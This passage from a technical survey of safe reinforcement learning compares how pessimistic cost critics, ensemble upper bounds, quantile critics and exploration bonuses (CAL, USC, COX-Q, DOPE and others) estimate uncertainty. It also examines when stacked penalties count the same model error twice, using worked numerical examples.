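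*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives another reason to worry about errors in cost estimates. If all reward estimates are too high by the same amount, they still rank the actions correctly and the policy can improve. Cost estimates need the right absolute values because the agent compares them with a budget. Primal-dual algorithms train the policy to maximize reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, raising $\lambda$ while the estimated cost is over budget and lowering it otherwise. If the true cost is 5.5, the estimate is 4.5 and the budget lies between them, $\lambda$ falls when it should rise, and the policy becomes less safe.

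### Upper bounds from several critics

The method in that paper, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), trains $E$ critics on the same data from different random starting weights. It then uses their mean plus a multiple of their standard deviation:

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a)=\frac1E\sum_{i=1}^{E}\hat Q_c^{\,i}(s,a)+k\,\operatorname{std}_i\,\hat Q_c^{\,i}(s,a)$$

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use the highest estimate instead:

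$$\hat Q_c^{+}(s,a)=\max_i\,\hat Q_c^{\,i}(s,a)$$

Suppose five critics estimate a policy's cost at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the budget is 5. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation 1.4. The table compares this with a second case, in which only one of the five critics has learned about a danger:

| Rule | Estimates 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Estimates 0, 0, 0, 0, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0, passes | 1.8, passes |
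| Mean plus 0.5 standard deviations | 4.7, passes | 3.6, passes |
| Mean plus 1 standard deviation | 5.4, fails | 5.4, fails |
| Maximum | 6.0, fails | 9.0, fails |

Both policies pass at a $k$ of 0.5, the setting in all but one of CAL's benchmark tasks. At a $k$ of 2, the bound from five critics is always at least as high as their maximum, because no value in a set of five can lie more than two standard deviations above the mean. Adding critics makes the maximum stricter. With normally distributed errors, the maximum averages 1.16 standard deviations above the true mean for five critics and 1.54 for ten. The standard deviation changes little, so with CAL's rule a designer can choose the number of critics and the degree of pessimism separately.

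CAL applies the margin only when it updates the policy and $\lambda$, so each critic still bootstraps from its own estimate without the margin. A margin inside the training target would compound just as an underestimate does. Adding 0.05 to the next state's estimated cost in every target would raise the critic's estimates by 4.95.

In tests on simulated robots, setting $k$ to 0 led to many more violations, and on two tasks, PointButton2 and CarButton1, the agent never settled on a policy within budget. Only $k$ differed between these runs, which is good evidence that the margin improves safety. Larger values lowered the cost further but could reduce reward. The number of critics mattered less, although extra critics helped more on the harder CarButton2 task.

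The upper bound failed to exceed the true cost early in training on PointButton2, where costs are rare. Critics trained on few collisions can all predict a cost near zero, just as an ensemble of cost predictors can.

CAL also has a second component, which changes the price of cost according to the distance from the budget:

$$\tilde\lambda=\max\big(0,\ \lambda-\rho\,(d-\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}})\big)$$

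With $\rho=10$ and a budget of 5, a bound of 5.4 raises $\lambda$ from 20 to 24, while a bound of 4.7 lowers it from 20 to 17. These updates steady the policy near the budget limit. As the agent collects more data there, the critics disagree less, which shrinks the margin.

CAL also ran on a real advertising platform with 47,244 advertisers, where the bidding policy could change only once a week and had to meet each advertiser's target return on investment. In the fourth week, CAL brought in more than twice as much revenue as the best of four alternatives. It also had the lowest violation rate, at 17.3 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for the next lowest. Even so, using an upper bound on estimated cost was far from ensuring that every advertiser's constraint held.

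Kwon and colleagues apply the maximum to an agent whose weights no longer change. The agent trains on many tasks in advance and then adapts to a new one by using its recent history as an input. At each step, a shield compares the estimated cost of each candidate action with the budget $B$ left in the episode, and multiplies the action's weight by

$$\exp\big(-\max(0,\ \hat Q_c^{+}-B)\big)$$

An action keeps 37 percent of its weight if its estimated cost exceeds the remaining budget by 1, and 5 percent if the excess is 3. The reduction depends on the unit of cost. In units a tenth as large, an excess of 1 becomes an excess of 10, and the shield reduces the action's weight almost to zero.

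Define an action's margin $b_t$ as the remaining budget minus the action's estimated cost. Kwon and colleagues prove that the best margin available at the next step satisfies

$$b_{t+1}\ \ge\ b_t-\Delta_t-L\,\varepsilon$$

$\Delta_t$ is the amount by which the critics' maximum falls short of the step's cost plus the estimated cost from the predicted next state. $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in that prediction, and $L$ is the most the estimate can change per unit of distance between states. The theorem thus separates critic error from dynamics error. But its guarantee is limited because the margin comes from the critics. If every critic predicts zero cost for the robot that can tip over, $\Delta_t$ stays at zero until the robot has fallen.

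After a short period of adaptation, the shielded agent earned more reward than an existing safe method in four of five benchmarks, and its average cost was the same or lower in all five. Violations occurred mostly at budgets close to zero. The comparison tests the whole shield, so it does not isolate the effect of the maximum.

### Raising costs during training

A single critic can also be pessimistic if its training favours high estimates. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, consider tasks in which a failure costs 1 and ends the episode, while every other step costs nothing. The critic therefore estimates the probability of failure. Its training minimizes

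$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(\hat Q_c-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\mathcal D}\big[\hat Q_c\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\hat Q_c\big]\Big)$$

The first term fits the usual bootstrapped target. The second lowers the estimates for actions in the stored data $\mathcal D$ and raises them for actions that the current policy would choose in the same states. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect.

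If the critic stores a separate number for each state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives the result of one update:

$$\hat Q_c(s,a)=y(s,a)+\alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathcal D}(a\mid s)}-1\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathcal D}(a\mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ in the data for state $s$. Suppose the robot turned left in 10 percent of the recorded cases and right in 90 percent, and the current policy chooses each half the time. The cost estimate for left rises by $4\alpha$ and the estimate for right falls by $0.44\alpha$. The average over the policy's choices rises by $1.8\alpha$. This average can never fall, but because estimates for individual actions can, the critic does not give an upper bound for every action.

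The correction depends on changes in the policy but not on the amount of data. If an action makes up half of the data and half of the policy's choices, the correction does not raise its cost estimate, whether the agent has tried it twice or two million times.

During real episodes, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and looks for one whose estimated failure probability is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each new policy's failure probability is at most

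$$\chi+\zeta+\gamma h^2\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}-h\Delta$$

Here $h=1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, $\chi$ is the failure probability the designer allows, $\zeta$ is a sampling error, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate of how much the policy's actions add to the risk. $\delta$ limits how far the policy can change in one update. Choosing one action with the new policy changes the risk by some average amount in each state, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest of these amounts. At a discount of 0.99, with $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon_C=0.001$, the third term alone is 1.4, but a probability cannot exceed 1. An overestimate of 0.014 would cancel this term, so the guarantee is informative only if the critic is pessimistic enough or the policy changes very slowly.

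Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to avoid traps, push a block or walk. It cut failure rates by up to half compared with earlier safe exploration methods and earned similar or better reward. An ensemble critic also came close to zero failures eventually, but the conservative critic did so much earlier in training. Each task had only four runs. Even with an allowed failure probability of 0, the agent failed quite often at first, since it had no other way to learn which states were dangerous.

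An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset cannot use new failures to correct its critic. In *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore train a pessimistic cost critic before they optimize the policy. They also keep the policy close to the one that collected the data, so the agent relies less on estimates for actions that are not in the dataset.

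### The Uncertain Safety Critic

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that conservative safety critics raise their cost estimates too widely. A policy improves by following the slope of the estimated cost, which indicates how a small change in action would reduce it. If the estimates are high everywhere, the slope is close to zero and gives the policy little guidance. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) raises the estimates mainly where the critic is uncertain.

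USC estimates uncertainty from a single critic. Let $g$ be the gradient of the critic's estimate with respect to its weights, which describes how the estimate responds to small changes in each weight. For each sample in a training batch, USC computes

$$u(s,a)=g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top+\epsilon I\Big)^{-1}g$$

The sum runs over the batch, and $\epsilon I$ is a small term that keeps the matrix invertible. The score is high when the estimate depends on parameters that the batch barely constrains. USC then gives the sample a weight $w=\log(1+u)$ and doubles it if the estimated cost is above the batch average.

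For each recorded step, USC adds a conservative term to the ordinary training loss:

$$\tfrac12\,w(s,a)\Big[\tilde Q_c(s,a)-\log\sum_{a'}\exp\tilde Q_c(s,a')\Big]$$

The $a'$ are random actions, and the tilde marks estimates that USC standardized within the batch. Minimizing this term raises the estimates for the random actions relative to the recorded one, most strongly where $w$ is high. The signs here follow Bethell and colleagues' verbal description. Their printed formula reverses them, which would lower the estimated cost of untried actions and is probably a misprint.

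USC's second step is meant to reduce the uncertainty. It picks the most uncertain samples and trains the critic towards costs interpolated from nearby samples with more certain estimates, giving closer neighbours more weight. For example, a point 1 centimetre from a neighbour with cost 0 and 3 centimetres from one with cost 8 gets a target of 2. Interpolation can remove needless caution in safe areas with little data. It also smooths out abrupt changes in cost, so a point just past the top of a staircase could get a target far below its true cost.

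Bethell and colleagues report about 40 percent fewer safety violations and an 83 percent lower error in the cost gradient. The average costs per episode during training put the first figure in context:

| Task (budget) | No safety mechanism | Standard critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
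| CarButton1 (5) | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.02 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) specify in a shorter version of the paper that the 40 percent figure comes from CarButton1 and compares USC with an algorithm that has no safety mechanism. The exact reduction is 37 percent, in average cost rather than the number of violations. The standard and conservative critics both had lower costs than USC on that task.

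The 83 percent figure comes from CarGoal2, where the mean squared error of the cost gradient was 0.58 for a standard critic and 0.10 for USC. The error was 1.95 for the conservative critic, which supports the argument that indiscriminate pessimism distorts the gradient. But the conservative critic separated hazardous areas from safe ones better than USC did.

USC's main advantage is reward. On CarButton2, it earned 7.69, compared with 6.45 for the conservative critic and 2.48 for the standard one. It completed the task in all ten test runs after training, while the standard critic's agent never did. Its safety record is weaker, with an average training cost over budget on four of the six tasks. In the test runs on CarGoal2, its cost averaged 20.3 against a budget of 5.

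The critic's errors rose almost steadily with its estimated uncertainty, so the uncertainty can be used to identify the less reliable cost estimates. Bethell and colleagues describe this as good calibration, but it only shows that the estimated uncertainty ranks the cost estimates correctly by reliability. Error bounds based on that uncertainty could still be far too narrow.

### COX-Q and the spread of possible costs

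The critics described so far predict the average total cost. A distributional critic predicts how the total cost varies from episode to episode, usually as a list of quantiles, such as the costs that 10, 50 and 90 percent of episodes stay below. This is attractive for safety because rare but severe accidents show up in the top quantiles.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) uses truncated quantile critics in an algorithm called COX-Q. To build a training target, COX-Q pools the quantiles from all its cost critics and discards the lowest few. This raises the average, which counteracts underestimation of the cost. Suppose two critics each output the quantiles 0, 2, 4 and 10, and the budget is 5. The average of all eight values is 4, which is within the budget, but without the two zeros it is 5.3, which is over it.

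The critics agree completely in this example, so the increase comes entirely from the spread of outcomes, not from a lack of data. If one critic instead output 2 for every quantile and the other output 6, each would predict a single outcome with no spread, and the two would disagree strongly. But discarding the lowest two values would raise the average only from 4 to 4.7.

For a critic with enough data, the spread in predicted cost is aleatoric, and it can be large even for a safe policy. Suppose a robot has a 0.00025 chance of tipping over on each step. At a discount of 0.99, its expected cost is 2.4, which is within a budget of 5. But most of that cost comes from a small share of episodes, so the standard deviation is 10.8 and the average over the worst 10 percent of episodes is 24. A perfect distributional critic would predict these same numbers, and more data would not reduce them. An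 agent that added one standard deviation to the expected cost would therefore always reject the policy. By contrast, a critic trained on a few hundred steps without a fall may predict no spread at all, even though the true risk is still highly uncertain.

The spread therefore can't replace disagreement between critics, but it is useful if the designer wants to limit bad outcomes as well as the average cost. For example, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) limits the average cost over the worst share of episodes, which is stricter than the budget in a CMDP.

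McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train several quantile critics to separate the environment's randomness from epistemic uncertainty. The spread of each critic's quantiles describes the randomness. The standard deviation across critics, computed for each quantile, estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

McCarthy and colleagues also show that this kind of caution can keep an agent from taking a path within the cost limit. In a small maze, a short path to the goal occasionally has a very high cost, while a longer path has a fixed cost within the limit. When the high cost was rare enough, WCSAC took neither path. They attribute this to cautious exploration and to overestimating the long path's cost. Their own algorithm, ORAC, explores with optimistic estimates of reward and cost, and found the long path.

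COX-Q measures disagreement in the same way and also subtracts it from the cost to find actions worth exploring. Its exploration is therefore optimistic, even though its critics are pessimistic in training. To control the risk, COX-Q makes an exploratory change to an action smaller if the mean cost estimate would otherwise exceed the budget.

On four simulated robots with speed limits, COX-Q soon reached test costs near zero and kept its training costs within budget. On five navigation tasks with rare collisions, Li and colleagues switched off the truncation, because discarding too many quantiles could hold back learning, and used the average of the upper quantiles as the cost estimate. The critics still underestimated costs early in training, and the agent went over budget before its costs settled below the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation, more than exploration, is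 the main obstacle when costs are rare.

In simulated driving, each method had one training run followed by 2,000 test episodes per scenario. COX-Q had fewer test collisions than CAL in all three scenarios: 12 versus 23 at an intersection, 21 versus 36 at a T-junction, and 99 versus 186 in overtaking. But CAL had fewer accidents during training in all three. One run is too few to establish the size of the difference, and the algorithms also explore differently, which may account for some of it.

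*COP-Q* (2026) presents another conservative method for robots that accounts for how errors in the reward and safety estimates vary together. It keeps the safety estimate pessimistic while reducing unnecessary pessimism about reward. Its uncertainty estimate does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and it can become unreliable when safety signals are rare and binary.

### Critics that learn from simulated data

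CAL, the conservative safety critic, USC, WCSAC, ORAC, COX-Q and COP-Q are all model-free. Kwon and colleagues' shield has a learned dynamics model, which shapes the agent's internal representation and supports the proof but is not used directly to choose actions. When critics learn from real transitions, a lack of data about an action leaves them uncertain about both its cost and where it leads. Disagreement between the critics can reflect both kinds of uncertainty, though imperfectly.

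This connection does not hold in a simulator, which can produce as many rollouts as computing time allows. The critics can then fit the simulated cost very closely and give nearly the same estimates, even if the simulator is wrong. Any remaining disagreement comes from fitting error, caused by too little training, different starting weights or states that rollouts rarely reach. An upper bound that allows for this error is still useful, but it bounds the cost in the simulator and does not account for the dynamics model's error.

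Suppose again that the robot has a 0.001 chance of tipping over on each step and a true expected cost of 9.0. The table gives the estimates of five fully trained critics under three arrangements. In the last two, one of five dynamics models contains the tipping move at its true rate and the other four lack it:

| Source of the critics' training data | Five estimates | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One dynamics model that lacks tipping | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
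| A model drawn at random for each simulated step | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | 1.9 |
| A separate model for each critic | 0, 0, 0, 0, 9.0 | 9.0 |

In the second arrangement, the simulated robot has a 0.0002 chance of tipping over on each step. All five critics learn the resulting cost of 1.9, so an ensemble of critics adds no protection even though the dynamics models disagree. A quantile critic would predict a wide spread of costs, but could not distinguish disagreement between the models from real randomness.

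Only the third arrangement preserves the disagreement about the dynamics. The maximum and the mean plus one standard deviation then both reject the policy, but CAL's usual $k$ of 0.5 would still accept it. Vignola and colleagues' SBSRL algorithm uses this pairing.

Pairing each critic with one dynamics model requires enough rollouts in every model to train its critic, and it cannot reveal a danger missing from all the models. The disagreement between critics also includes fitting error. A designer could estimate this error by training two critics for each dynamics model, since a gap between critics trained on the same model cannot come from a difference in dynamics.

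The conservative safety critic's correction can vanish in a simulator, because it depends on the difference between the policy's choices and the stored data, and fresh rollouts of the current policy contain no such difference. Raising the estimates for simulated states and actions and lowering them for recorded real ones could restore it, making the critic more pessimistic where rollouts differ from the real data. USC's score would need a similar change, because on simulated batches it measures how well simulated samples constrain the critic. COX-Q's truncation would still raise the estimates, but by an amount that depends on how random the simulator is.

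## When two penalties charge for the same error

Each component that a designer makes pessimistic adds an amount to the predicted cost. The agent needs all of these amounts if they cover different errors, but if two cover the same error, the agent counts that error twice and may reject safe policies.

### Two bonuses for two unknowns

In problems with finitely many states and actions, adding two amounts can be provably right. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, consider an agent that knows neither the dynamics nor the costs. Episodes last $H$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and there is no discount. The agent plans with the pessimistic cost

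$$\bar c(s,a)=\hat c(s,a)+b_c(s,a)+b_p(s,a)$$

The cost bonus $b_c$ allows for error in the estimated step cost $\hat c$, and the dynamics bonus $b_p$ is an uncertainty penalty for errors in next-state prediction. Both bonuses shrink as the agent gathers data. The agent solves the planning problem exactly with a linear program, so it has no cost critic and no critic error.

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, tightened DOPE into an algorithm called DOPE+ and explained why the agent needs both bonuses. Write $J(c,p)$ for a policy's expected total cost under step costs $c$ and dynamics $p$, and let $\hat p$ be the dynamics model the agent plans with. Then

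$$J(c,p)\ \le\ J(c,\hat p)+\big|J(c,p)-J(c,\hat p)\big|\ \le\ J(\hat c+b_c,\hat p)+J(b_p,\hat p)$$

The bonuses $b_p$ and $b_c$ cover separate terms of the error split, so neither makes the other redundant. Without $b_p$, the constraint limits only the cost in the planning model, which includes no cost for tipping over if the model never predicts that the robot will tip. An agent without $b_c$ can predict every fall and still score a tipped robot as harmless.

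The dynamics bonus is much larger. After $n$ visits to a state and action, with a logarithmic factor $L$ that is the same in both formulas, the leading terms are

$$b_c=\sqrt{\frac{L}{n}},\qquad b_p\approx 2H\cdot 2\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,L}{n}},\qquad \frac{b_p}{b_c}\approx 4H\sqrt{|S|}$$

With three states and 30-step episodes, the ratio is 208. DOPE's original bonus could grow as data came in, which undermined a step in the proof, so Yu and colleagues corrected it to this $b_p$, which never grows.

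The factor $H$ plays the same role as $V_{\max}$ in CAP's penalty, and $\sqrt{|S|}$ is there because the error can spread over $|S|$ possible next states. Part of the remaining factor of 4 is there because DOPE plans optimistically. To encourage exploration, it uses whichever plausible dynamics model predicts the highest reward within the constraint. That model and the true dynamics can lie on opposite sides of the estimate, so the bonus has to cover twice the distance. An agent that planned with the estimate itself would need only half the dynamics bonus.

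Even without double counting, the total penalty can be so large early in training that no policy satisfies the penalized constraint. DOPE therefore runs a safe baseline policy until the penalties have shrunk enough. An earlier algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses a larger penalty. When Bura and colleagues tested it on two small problems, it ran its baseline policy for long stretches and lost much more reward than DOPE, although neither algorithm violated the constraint. DOPE's optimistic dynamics may account for some of the difference, since OptPess-LP is optimistic only about reward.

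### The law of total variance

DOPE's bonus allows for a change of up to $H$ in later cost at every step. This is too cautious, because the whole episode can cost at most $H$. The law of total variance gives a tighter limit. Let $v_h(s)$ be the expected cost from step $h$ onward. If the policy and the step costs are not themselves random, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{total cost})=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\operatorname{Var}\big(v_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big)\Big]$$

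*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for reward and adds a term for reward noise.

Suppose the robot that has a 0.001 chance of tipping over on each step runs for a 100-step episode. Bounding each step's variance by $H^2$ gives 10,000 per step and a million in total. The actual variance of the total cost is about 300, and it cannot exceed 2,500 for any policy because the total lies between 0 and 100.

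A short proof in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) leads to a limit of $2H^2$. It writes each variance as the mean of a square minus the square of a mean. After regrouping, each step contributes at most

$$v_h^2-\big(\mathbb E\,v_{h+1}\big)^2=\big(v_h-\mathbb E\,v_{h+1}\big)\big(v_h+\mathbb E\,v_{h+1}\big)$$

The first factor, the cost of the current step, is at most 1, and the second is at most $2H$. The sum over $H$ steps is therefore at most $2H^2$, the same limit that Yu and colleagues use in place of $H^3$.

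The dynamics bonus depends on standard deviations. If $H$ steps share a total variance of $2H^2$, the sum of their standard deviations is largest when all steps are equal, and each standard deviation is then $\sqrt{2H}$. A typical step therefore needs a bonus proportional to $\sqrt H$ instead of $H$. With the constants from the full proof, DOPE+ replaces the factor $2H$ with $8\sqrt H$, which is smaller only for episodes longer than 16 steps:

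| Episode length $H$ | DOPE factor $2H$ | DOPE+ factor $8\sqrt H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 24 |
| 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 30 | 60 | 44 |
| 100 | 200 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 253 |

The tighter bonus lowers the upper bound on regret, the total reward the agent loses over $K$ episodes compared with always using the best safe policy. If $d$ is the budget and $d_b$ is the expected cost of the baseline policy, the bound falls from order $H^3|S|\sqrt{|A|K}/(d-d_b)$ to order $H^{2.5}|S|\sqrt{|A|K}/(d-d_b)$. The number of episodes in which the agent must run the baseline policy falls from order $H^4$ to order $H^3$.

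These results apply to very large amounts of data. The DOPE+ bonus has additional terms that shrink faster with $n$ but start out very large. With three states, two actions, 30-step episodes and a 5 percent failure probability, one of them is still about 170,000 per step after 200,000 visits. In an experiment with 30-step episodes on a three-state problem, DOPE+ lost less reward than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither violated the constraint. The experiment probably used smaller constants, since an agent with the full theoretical bonus would never have left its baseline policy.

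### Independent and correlated errors

Adding two bonuses is always safe, but it can be wasteful even when they cover different errors. Suppose errors in the cost model give a policy's predicted total cost a standard deviation of 3, and errors in the dynamics model give it a standard deviation of 4. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two errors, their sum has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma=\sqrt{3^2+4^2+2\rho\cdot3\cdot4}$$

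If the two models' errors have standard deviations of 3 and 4 and are independent ($\rho=0$), the combined error has a standard deviation of 5, because an underestimate from one model often partly cancels an overestimate from the other. If the errors are fully correlated ($\rho=1$), the combined standard deviation is 7. Adding the two standard deviations gives 7 in both cases. Proofs add them because the sum is an upper bound whatever the correlation is.

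The dynamics and cost estimates can both be very uncertain in the same places without their errors being correlated. In DOPE, both bonuses are large wherever the agent has little data, but if its few cost measurements there happened to be low, that doesn't make its sample of next states any more or less likely to be misleading. The errors can be correlated when the two models share a component. If a camera-based agent mistakes a glass door for open space, its dynamics model predicts that the robot will pass through and its cost model predicts no collision, so both errors make the same plan look safer than it is.

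An agent can avoid assuming a value for $\rho$ by training several pairs of dynamics and cost models and computing each pair's total cost. The spread of the totals then reflects any correlation within the pairs. The spread still does not reveal the glass door if every pair makes the same mistake.

Adding the penalties for two independent errors makes the total only modestly too high. The excess is largest, at 41 percent, when the errors are equally large. In DOPE, where the dynamics bonus is 208 times the cost bonus, combining them as independent errors would reduce the total by less than half a percent. With $m$ equal, independent errors, the sum is too high by a factor of $\sqrt m$.

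*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) shows how separate bounds for each state can overstate the total error. In its example, the agent moves to one of many states at random and receives a reward there. If there are 100 states, 10,000 episodes and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1, each state gets about 100 visits, so its estimated reward has a standard error of 0.1. The average over all states has a standard error of only 0.01, but an agent that uses the upper bound for every state at once allows for an error ten times as large. Osband and Van Roy wrote about optimistic agents, but the arithmetic is the same for pessimistic ones. Separate bounds do let a planner handle each state on its own, and Osband and Van Roy argue that the tighter joint bounds would probably be intractable to optimize over.

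### Adding up uncertainty over time

An uncertainty penalty is a sum over time steps, so it is larger than necessary when errors partly cancel, as independent errors do in ActSafe's rollouts. Suppose each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the discount is 0.99. The discounted standard deviations add up to $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$, but the standard deviation of the total discounted error is $0.1/\sqrt{1-0.99^2}$, or about 0.71.

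An uncertainty Bellman equation does this calculation for a whole decision problem. It passes variance back from later states to earlier ones, much as a critic passes back cost. The version in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) gives an upper bound on the variance. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found an exact version. Let $V^p(s)$ be a policy's expected future cost under plausible dynamics $p$, and let $U(s)$ be the variance of $V^p(s)$ over all plausible dynamics. Then

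$$U(s)=\gamma^2\,\omega(s)+\gamma^2\,\mathbb E_{\bar p}\big[U(s')\big]$$

$$\omega(s)=\operatorname{Var}_{\bar p}\big[\bar V(s')\big]-\mathbb E_p\Big[\operatorname{Var}_p\big[V^p(s')\big]\Big]$$

Bars mark averages over the plausible dynamics. The discount is squared because multiplying an error by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. The first part of $\omega$ is the total variance in the next state's expected cost. The second part subtracts the variance due to randomness in the environment, so that $U$ measures only epistemic uncertainty. A pessimistic agent could add a multiple of $\sqrt{U}$ to its predicted cost once, instead of adding a penalty at every step.

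The best earlier bound left out part of this subtraction. In a small example by Luis and colleagues, it gave a variance of 21.3, which is 36 percent above the true value of 15.7. A safety margin based on the standard deviation would be only about 16 percent too high.

The exact equation requires that errors at different states are independent and that no state is visited twice in an episode. Luis and colleagues regard the second condition as mild, because adding the time step to the state makes every visit a new state. But adding the time step does not make the errors independent. Suppose the robot's tipping chance is the same on every step, and the agent estimates it as 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.001. If each step's error were independent, the total cost would have a standard deviation of 0.62. But the same unknown number causes the error on every step, so the errors add up in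 full and the standard deviation is, to a first approximation, 8.2. In this example, the sum over steps that looked wasteful above is correct, and a margin based on independence would be about thirteen times too small.

Neural networks also violate the independence condition, because the same weights produce the predictions for many states. The equation can then return negative variances, which Luis and colleagues prevent by setting negative values of $\omega$ to zero.

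Their experiments used the variance for optimistic exploration and had no cost constraint. The exact equation led to faster learning than the earlier bound in two gridworlds. In one, which has seven connected rooms and allows repeat visits, the plain variance across an ensemble of value estimates was much larger and slowed learning. Some of this extra variance may have been real, since an error about a room recurs every time the agent returns to it. Underestimating the variance is a minor problem for exploration, but it can lead a safety-constrained agent to accept a policy that exceeds its budget.

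*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) gives the state-action version of the equation, which a critic needs to compare actions.

### An upper bound on a critic that learned penalized costs

A common way to stack penalties is to add an uncertainty penalty to every simulated step, train several cost critics on the result, and take an upper bound over the critics. Whether this counts dynamics uncertainty twice depends on why the critics disagree.

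Suppose again that one of five dynamics models contains the tipping move at its true rate of 0.001 per step. The true expected cost is 9.0. Let the uncertainty penalty be 0.099, the amount CAP's theory requires for an error of this size, on every step while the robot is upright. If all five critics learn in one model that lacks the move, each predicts a cost of 9.9, all of it from the penalty. The critics agree, so the upper bound adds at most a margin for fitting error, which the dynamics penalty does not cover.

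If each critic learns from its own dynamics model, the critic whose model contains the move predicts both the real falls and the penalty for failing to predict them:

| Pessimism | Predicted cost |
|---|---|
| Penalty only, in a model that lacks tipping | 9.9 |
| Highest of five paired critics, no penalty | 9.0 |
| Highest of five paired critics, trained on penalized costs | 18.0 |

The policy's true cost is 9.0, which is within a budget of 12. The agent would accept the policy under either method alone but reject it under both together.

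The penalty can also enlarge the disagreement between critics. If each critic fits its target to within about 10 percent, a target of 4 leaves a spread of about 0.4. A penalty of 6 raises the target to 10 and the spread to about 1. The upper bound then includes a margin for errors in learning the penalty itself.

The same combination is standard for reward in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two such methods. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty about the next state, and MOBILE subtracts one for uncertainty about the critic's training target. An algorithm such as Soft Actor-Critic then learns from the penalized values. In its usual form, Soft Actor-Critic adds further pessimism by taking the lower of two critics' reward estimates.

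### A penalty on top of a worst-case model

The doubling in the table can occur without critics. An agent that computes each model's penalized cost exactly and keeps the highest also gets 18.0.

A worst-case model and an uncertainty penalty are two ways to account for the same model error. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes the uncertainty penalty as a soft form of planning against the worst plausible model. For an uncertain reward function with known dynamics, *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) proves that planning for the worst case is equivalent to adding a suitable penalty. For uncertain dynamics, SOOPER's theorem shows that a large enough penalty already gives an upper bound on the worst-case cost. Adding the same penalty to the worst-case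 model therefore counts the dynamics error twice.

A small addition can still be justified if the search covers only some of the plausible models. SBSRL reduces its budget by a margin for the distance between the true dynamics and the nearest sampled model. This margin covers only the error that the samples miss, whereas a penalty based on the full disagreement between the samples would count error that the search already covers.

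Even a single penalty can determine an agent's behaviour. Ni and colleagues trained an agent on data from one arm of a two-armed slot machine. The agent's estimated uncertainty was about ten times larger for the untried arm, so with a large enough penalty it always chose the familiar arm, even when the other paid more. Their method has no uncertainty penalty and averages over plausible models. Across 33 datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. But these tasks had no cost budget, and averaging over models can hide a danger that appears in only one of them.

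### Maxima that recur in LAMBDA

LAMBDA (As et al.) trains its cost critic on the highest of five cost estimates, each of which includes the critic's own prediction of later cost. Predictions from a critic trained on a maximum therefore enter the next five estimates, and the agent again takes the highest. This is a reading of the algorithm, and no experiment has measured the effect separately.

If each maximum adds $m$ to a 15-step estimate, the total increase $B$ satisfies

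$$B=m+\gamma^{15}B,\qquad B=\frac{m}{1-\gamma^{15}}$$

At LAMBDA's discount of 0.995, $B$ is about 13.8 times $m$, so if each maximum adds 0.5, $B$ is about 6.9. LAMBDA also blends in estimates from shorter rollouts, which rely on the critic sooner and would make the effect larger.

The repeated maximum estimates the cost as if the dynamics could switch to the worst sampled model at every bootstrap. If icy ground is the main danger in one model and a weak motor in another, the estimate can combine the ice now with the weak motor later. The real robot has only one set of dynamics, so this overstates the cost even when one of the five models is exactly right. An adversary that picks a separate deviation at every state overstates the cost in the same way.

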